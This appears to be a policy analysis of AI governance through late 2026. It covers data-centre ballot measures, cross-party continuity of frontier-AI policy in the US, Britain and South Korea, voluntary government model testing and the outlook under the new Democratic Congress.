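Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on November 3, 2026, and favoured limits in 40 of them. This count comes from *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The National Law Review gives the same total after votes were counted in all 41 places.

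It would be wrong to say that 40 restrictions passed. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The 27 consisted of:

- five complete bans
- twelve partial bans, such as bans on large sites only
- three six-month moratoriums
- two extensions of zoning rules
- two requirements for voters to approve certain projects
- two statements of opposition with no legal force
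- one demand for financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks

Seven of the 13 defeated measures were also non-binding, bringing the total number of advisory votes to nine out of 40. In most of the other defeats, voters kept existing rules in place, for example by refusing to rezone land for industry. The only exception to the trend was the small town of Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large developments.

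Other totals differ because of what they include and when they were compiled. Engadget found 45 measures in the tracker that most newspapers used, with five places yet to report. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites the same consultants for a count of 44 restrictive measures approved. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites 47 measures and 44 rejections of data centres, with two results outstanding. Some reports count communities rather than measures, which gives a lower number for Ohio, where the city of Wilmington alone voted on four measures.

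By Bonatesta's breakdown, 21 of the 40 results came from Ohio. Voters in Piqua banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved a project for Meta, including the mayor. This is policy feedback working against pursuit, because the people who bear a concentrated burden punished the officials responsible. But owners who already had permission are largely safe. WVXU expects projects with permits to go ahead, according to *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), and the National Law Review notes that state law often protects existing approvals.

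### Why opposing a data centre differs from limiting frontier models

Most people who oppose having a data centre nearby do not give AI as the reason. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults in which 65 percent opposed a data centre near their home, as did 52 percent of Republicans. When people explained their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Angela Huffman, who organised against a project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told WOWO that she did not oppose AI in general.

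A local ban on data centres has little effect on a frontier model. The developer can train the same model in another county, and many data centres do unrelated work, such as storing files or streaming video. The most common measure in the Midwest capped electricity use at around 25 megawatts, whatever the computers were doing. People who fear superintelligence have little reason to care which town the chips are in.

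The two groups can therefore want different things from Congress. Cheaper electricity and a quieter site could satisfy many opponents of a data centre, even without any test or limit on the models it runs. The permitting law that Trump signed in December follows this approach. It speeds up construction and, in the version Crowell & Moring describe, directs federal regulators to protect households from the extra power costs.

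Opposition to data centres overlaps with support for slowing AI development. In the exit poll, voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. If enough places refused large sites, companies would have less computing power for training. In separate polling that Wiblin cites, 67 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. William Lawrence, a Democrat newly elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development, but his victory does not show how many of his voters wanted the pause.

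## What changes of government have done to AI policy

Opposition parties took power in Britain (July 2024), the United States (January 2025) and South Korea (June 2025), and each new government inherited AI policies from its opponents. Britain changed prime minister again in July 2026, but Labour stayed in office, so that change is a weaker test of cross-party consensus. The table compares the main policies before and after each change.

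| Change | Policy inherited | What the successor did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Biden to Trump | Duty on developers to report on their largest models (2023) | Ended it on his first day and has not replaced it | Revoked |
| US, Biden to Trump | AI Safety Institute (2023) | Kept its testing work, narrowed its aims and twice changed its name | Renamed |
| US, Biden to Trump | Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI (2024) | Issued lighter rules in April 2025 | Weakened |
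| US, Biden to Trump | Federal land for AI data centres (January 2025) | Replaced the order with a broader one in July 2025 | Revoked, but aim kept |
| US, Biden to Trump | Companies' voluntary safety promises (2023) | Neither cancelled nor enforced them | Kept by default |
| US, Biden to Trump | States' freedom to pass AI laws | Congress refused to remove it, and Trump challenged it by executive order | Kept, under challenge |
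| Britain, Sunak to Starmer | AI Safety Institute (2023) | Kept it and changed its name in 2025 | Renamed |
| Britain, Sunak to Starmer | No binding law on frontier models | Promised a law but introduced no bill | Kept despite the promise |
| Britain, Sunak to Starmer | Supercomputer in Edinburgh (2023) | Cancelled it in 2024 and restored it in 2025 | Revoked, then restored |
| Britain, Starmer to Burnham (same party) | Labour's promise of binding regulation (2024) | Opposed a backbencher's ban and introduced no bill of his own | Never enacted |
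| South Korea, Yoon to Lee | AI Basic Act (2024) | Brought it into force on time but suspended fines | Kept, with weak enforcement |
| South Korea, Yoon to Lee | Presidential AI committee (2024) | Replaced it with a stronger one | Renamed |

### Compulsory reports and voluntary tests in the United States

Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model and how it had performed in safety tests. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 setting a regular reporting schedule but never finalized it, so no separate rule remained in force.

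Other parts of Biden's policy continued in a different form. Trump's budget office replaced the rules on how federal agencies use AI, but still required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and take extra care with uses that could harm people's rights or safety. In his last week in office, Biden had ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres. Trump replaced that order with one that had the same aim but dropped Biden's clean energy conditions.

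The voluntary promises are the clearest case of a policy that survived because the next administration ignored it. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would, among other things, have their models tested before release. Trump's administration has neither cancelled these promises nor held anyone to them, and leaving them in place required no effort or decision.

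The survival of the AI Safety Institute is better evidence of agreement, because Trump's officials had to decide what to do with it. The Biden administration had set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. By spring 2025, Trump had revoked the order behind it, its first director had left, and no law required the department to keep it. Trump's officials had also left it out of the American delegation to an AI summit in Paris. But an early draft of the announcement renaming the institute gave it largely the same responsibilities, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

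In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that innovators would no longer face limits imposed "under the guise of national security". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a sharp ideological break. The centre was to promote American competitiveness, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by a group that campaigns for AI rules, quotes a statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission and crediting bipartisan support. The two accounts are compatible, because the centre's purpose changed but it still made voluntary agreements with developers and tested models for risks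 involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Lutnick's decision is therefore good evidence that both parties want the government to test frontier models for threats to national security, but weak evidence that they support restriction, since the centre cannot require developers to hand over a model or stop its release. The centre is also cheap, with funding that the Associated Press (2026) puts at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

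Because no law protects the centre, officials can easily reorganise it. According to CIO Dive, NIST announced in May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the centre evaluate new models before release, then later took the announcement down. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A June draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a director and for a study of whether the centre should become an agency within the department, with recommendations on its powers and funding. Such a law would make it harder for a later president to dismantle the centre quietly.

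### The order of June 2026

Trump moved back towards oversight sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, and no election caused the change. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software weaknesses. That alarmed some federal officials and pushed the White House to support safety measures, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

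The companies and Trump's own allies then weakened the plan. A draft from May gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, but Trump postponed the signing hours before the ceremony. He had reportedly received calls from technology leaders and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Many AI companies had wanted a shorter review (Gold, 2026, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*). The version Trump signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days.

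*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, directs officials to design classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

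Biden's order required companies to hand over information but did not give the government the right to test their models. Under Trump's order, companies can give the government access to their models voluntarily. It covers only cyber capabilities, while Biden's also covered biological weapons and systems that might evade human control. But both presidents came to want federal experts to examine the most powerful models early. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the new assessments may build on the centre's existing testing, which began under Biden. Trump adopted this position against the advice of people close to him and after a year and a half of loosening controls. His decision is therefore stronger evidence of agreement than the centre's survival in 2025, although the agreement covers only voluntary tests.

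In late September another order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the new term for now means only what federal law already calls AI, not systems beyond human ability. Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response to the technology's risks, including how companies report hacks. Its deadline falls around the start of February 2027, soon after the new Congress convenes.

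### The 99–1 vote on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into a tax and spending bill that ran to about a thousand pages. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had voted for it without knowing about the ban and would otherwise have voted no. The House vote was therefore poor evidence of what members thought about AI.

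In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium so that states regulating AI would lose access to some federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, but abandoned the deal a day later and proposed removing the moratorium. Many Republican governors also opposed the moratorium because they did not want to lose power to Washington. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis against.

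Cruz was one of the 99 senators who voted to remove his own proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. He no longer had the votes to save it, so there was little point in voting to keep it. The result shows that this moratorium had lost its majority, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. Republican leaders tried to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again.

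On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and linked broadband money to a state's AI rules, much as Senator Ted Cruz had tried to (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). It also asked officials to draft a national law that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure or states' own use of AI.

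The order has not stopped states from regulating AI. By June 2026, New York and California had passed laws on frontier models, and the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. State laws have survived at the federal level because Congress sided with their defenders when it had to choose. The defenders wanted different state laws but agreed that the federal government should not stop states from passing them. A Republican governor protecting his state's powers and a Democrat worried about catastrophic risk could both oppose the moratorium, even though they might never support the same AI bill.

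### Britain keeps the institute and drops the law

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park. AI companies at the summit agreed to share their models with governments before public release. By July 2024 the institute had ten times the funding of its American counterpart, according to Time. The Conservatives chose not to make the companies' cooperation compulsory, arguing that early rules might miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. They also accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, so they differed from Labour partly on timing.

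Labour promised to act sooner. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, said a Labour government would force companies by law to give it their test results. The manifesto that summer promised binding regulation, and Labour won the election with a majority of more than 170 seats. Kyle became technology secretary and said he would soon consult on a bill. Fourteen months later there had been no consultation, as the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney complained in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025).

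Labour kept the institute. Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and said its work would not change, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a release from his department, DSIT. It would still study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and it gained a team on criminal misuse. The release also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Later that year the Trump administration also renamed its own institute and gave it a narrower security role.

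The British institute is among the best evidence of cross-party agreement on frontier AI. Conservatives created it, and Labour reviewed its role and continued to fund it. Labour cancelled another Conservative project, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, in August 2024 to save money, then restored it the following June. In *The Question the Machine Asks*, Towler mocks the government for cancelling the supercomputer and then publishing an AI strategy that depended on computing power. Towler is a former head of press for Reform UK and hardly neutral, but the episode does show that a party can share its rival's aim and still cut a project that serves it.

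### Why no bill followed

Labour's majority was large enough to keep its promise without any opposition votes, so the reason it did not must lie within the government. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article by a supporter of a ban on superintelligence, blames "competing priorities". That is probably true but incomplete, since ministers also chose which priorities came first.

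Hansen, writing from the left, argues that the Labour government put growth and deregulation ahead of safety. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, pursued a "Regulating for Growth" bill, and Starmer signed a technology deal with Trump. Hansen attributes much of this to the influence of American technology companies. But a government desperate for growth might have made the same choices without their lobbying, so Hansen's argument is stronger on the direction Labour took than on who was responsible for it.

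Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, suggested another reason in September 2026 (Hughes, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). He thinks ministers want to stay aligned with Washington partly because the institute has special access to American models. If he is right, the policy both parties support makes the binding law less likely, because companies share their models voluntarily and a British law that annoyed them or Trump might put that access at risk.

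Voluntary access is also weak because developers can refuse it. That month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The government answered that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model. Kyle's promised law would have covered test results, so it might not have secured access to the model, but it would have left developers less choice.

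Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued at Labour's conference in autumn 2026 that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He therefore saw no need for "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese called this an overstatement. Copyright owners may bring a civil lawsuit against a developer that trains on their material without permission, but the law does not forbid training frontier models. The argument also does not address models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain.

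### A new prime minister and a backbench ban

AI policy changed little at first after Burnham took office in July 2026. He later gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table and told MPs that colleagues from every party could join the discussion. Narayan wanted a middle course between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

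On September 8 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. The bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as a system capable of seriously damaging national security. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", and commit Britain to seeking an international ban, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Effects are harder to measure in advance than a number of days or operations, so a regulator would have to decide which unfinished systems were dangerous enough to stop.

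Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek a global agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians, 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced the bill under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to make a case, and such bills rarely become law without government help.

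The letter shows that concern crosses party lines, but it falls well short of elite consensus, and the parties' current leaders disagree. Only about 5 percent of the members of the two houses signed it, and several of the best-known signatories, such as the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, had held office under earlier leaders.

The Liberal Democrats are the most openly in favour of rules. Their leader, Ed Davey, compared AI to nuclear weapons at the party's conference in September and said technology billionaires could not be left to police themselves, according to Bors' *Atomkatasztrófával ér fel az AI?* (2026). Bors is a sensationalist Hungarian tabloid, but Davey also pressed Burnham in the Commons about Anthropic's withheld model. Olney had already asked the government to give AISI a basis in law and powers over the most advanced systems, which is close to what Labour promised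 in 2024.

The Conservatives resist new rules but have said less about the danger. Koopman reports that in July Badenoch warned about overregulation and also complained about expensive energy and weak capital markets. Towler looked for a Conservative philosophy of AI and found only "a posture toward regulation". Some Conservatives disagree with that posture, including Chris Holmes, a peer who has twice introduced a bill to create an AI regulator.

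Reform UK's position is the hardest to establish. Its 2024 manifesto had no policy on frontier models, and in 2025 the party promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and other internet services. That promise suggests it would dislike a new technology regulator, but the Act raised arguments about free speech that a law on testing models would not necessarily raise. Labour could probably pass a bill but could not count on its rivals to keep it, because one opposition party is asking for a law, another is warning against it and Reform has been largely silent.

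### The attack and the letter of November 2026

In the last week of November a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. On November 30 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. He also cited a letter from AISI about recursive self-improvement. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems.

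Measurements supported part of the institute's concern. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber task an AI system could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. These figures show rapid improvement in one skill but do not establish that AI can improve itself without people, which may be why the institute expressed so much uncertainty.

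Burnham asked other countries to agree on four guardrails in a "Manchester Compact". Under these, people should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. The Budget had added £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street.

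Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent, but his statement did not include a bill on frontier developers. The one law he promised to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, requires possible victims of an attack, such as hospitals, energy suppliers and data centres, to report serious incidents within 24 hours. He may yet go further, since officials had threatened in September to legislate if developers withheld information about new models. By early December he had given AI far more attention than Starmer had, but British law required no more of frontier developers than it had under the Conservatives.

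### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its AI law during a constitutional crisis. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, declared martial law, and the National Assembly impeached him eleven days later. On December 26, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The same day, most of Yoon's People Power Party boycotted a vote on new judges for the court that would rule on his impeachment. The next day, the Assembly also impeached the acting president.

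The parties had settled the substance of the AI law before the crisis. The Assembly's science committee had merged 19 bills from both sides into one text and approved it in November. An earlier bill had favoured industry more, letting companies launch products first and face rules later. Human rights groups objected to it, and it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

Much of the Act promotes AI. It requires a national plan every three years and supports research, training data, data centres and small companies. It also requires companies to tell users when a service relies on generative AI and to label the output. Providers of systems used in fields such as health care, hiring and lending must manage the risks. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power must assess dangers throughout a model's life and monitor safety incidents.

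This combination helps explain the near-unanimous vote. Members who cared mainly about growth could accept the duties in exchange for state support, while those who cared mainly about safety could accept the subsidies in exchange for the duties. Voting against the duties would also have meant voting against help for Korean industry while the country was trying to catch up with the United States and China. Companies also had reason to accept the bargain, because it gave them a single set of definitions and mild penalties.

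The low penalties probably mattered as much to the Act's broad support as the subsidies did. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the Act bans no kind of AI. Civil society groups complained that it did too little for people harmed by the technology. One law is not enough to show how many of the 260 votes would have survived a tougher text, but the Act's measures to promote AI clearly won broad support more easily than deep support.

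Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025, after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon. He promised to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and proposed tripling the government's AI spending to about 10 trillion won in 2026. Before his election, Hwang Jung-a of his party had introduced a bill to delay the Act's duties by three years.

Lee's government brought the Act into force on schedule, on January 22, 2026, but said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Its decree applied the strictest safety duties only to models that reached a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and met further conditions. The science ministry said it knew of no model that met them all.

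Lee's government chose to keep the Act, since ministers had to write the decree and had a proposal for delay in front of them. But this was an easy test of whether the policy could survive a change of government, because Lee's Democratic Party, which already held a majority in the Assembly in 2024, had helped write the law and voted for it. His government can start fining companies from January 2027. If it repeatedly extends the grace period instead, the industrial support will have lasted but the restrictions will have gone mostly unenforced.

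American legislators have moved away from the Korean approach of combining research money with safety rules. Obernolte and Trahan's draft did the same, but splitting it into 11 bills lets members vote for the money and ignore the rules. Recombining the bills might attract more Republicans, but it risks giving every committee chair a reason to hold up the whole package.

### What the Democratic majorities will test

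Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reports that the party has 260 of the 435 House seats, after a recount in Minnesota confirmed another victory on December 3, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Republicans have 173 House seats and are favoured to win the last two, both in Louisiana, in runoffs on December 12. With the extra seat, Democrats might need 30 House Republicans to override a veto, down from 31.

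The new Congress creates divided government from January 3, 2027, with Trump in office for two more years. This period can therefore show how broad and deep agreement on AI is, but not whether it will last. AI will also compete with other issues for Congress's time. The early votes listed in The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) concern health care, and Democrats are preparing many investigations of the administration.

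Trump has rejected binding rules at home and told the United Nations in September that the United States would "only encourage super intelligence". In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation. Democrats could respond with a modest bill that Trump might sign, or a strong one that he would probably veto.

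If Trump signs a law requiring tests or incident reports, both parties will have accepted a binding federal limit on frontier developers for the first time. His signature would be good evidence of agreement if the law were a separate bill that he had publicly supported. If it were a clause in a defence or spending bill, he might have signed only because he wanted the rest of the bill. Either way, a change of president would not test the law until January 2029.

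A successful override would be the most striking result, because dozens of Republicans would have to reject their president's position on a subject closely identified with him. If some of their leaders joined them, that would be strong evidence that the parties in Congress agreed, even though the White House did not.

If an override failed, the number of Republicans who voted for it would be more informative than the outcome. Nine Republican senators voting with a united Democratic party would suggest that cross-party support had nearly survived the president's opposition. If only two did so, it would suggest that Democrats had passed their own policy and that safety rules for frontier AI were becoming a party issue.

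Congress might also send Trump no bill. Republicans could block one in the Senate, which would make their opposition plain. But Democrats disagree about bans, state laws and which committee should be in charge, and some may prefer to keep AI as an issue for the 2028 election. If they never bring a bill to the floor of the House, where they could pass it alone, they would resemble Labour after 2024, which had a large majority and made many promises but passed no law.

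Funding for CAISSI, the testing centre, may test cross-party support sooner than any of the main AI bills. Congress will have to set its budget for the financial year that begins in October 2027. Democrats, whose party created the institute, will be asked to fund it under the name Trump's administration gave it, and perhaps under White House management. If Congress increased the budget substantially and Trump accepted, that would show that both parties now want serious testing. If Democrats cut the money because they distrust the people running CAISSI, a change in control of Congress could damage an institution that survived Trump's return to office.

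The elections also strengthened the states in the dispute over preemption. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and won new attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general usually defend state laws in court, so Trump's litigation task force will meet more resistance. If Democratic states pass strict rules while Congress is deadlocked, Republicans who voted against the moratorium in 2025 may find it more attractive.

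The next president takes office on January 20, 2029. A Democrat would inherit Trump's voluntary testing scheme and could keep it, try to make it compulsory, or revoke it as Trump revoked Biden's order.
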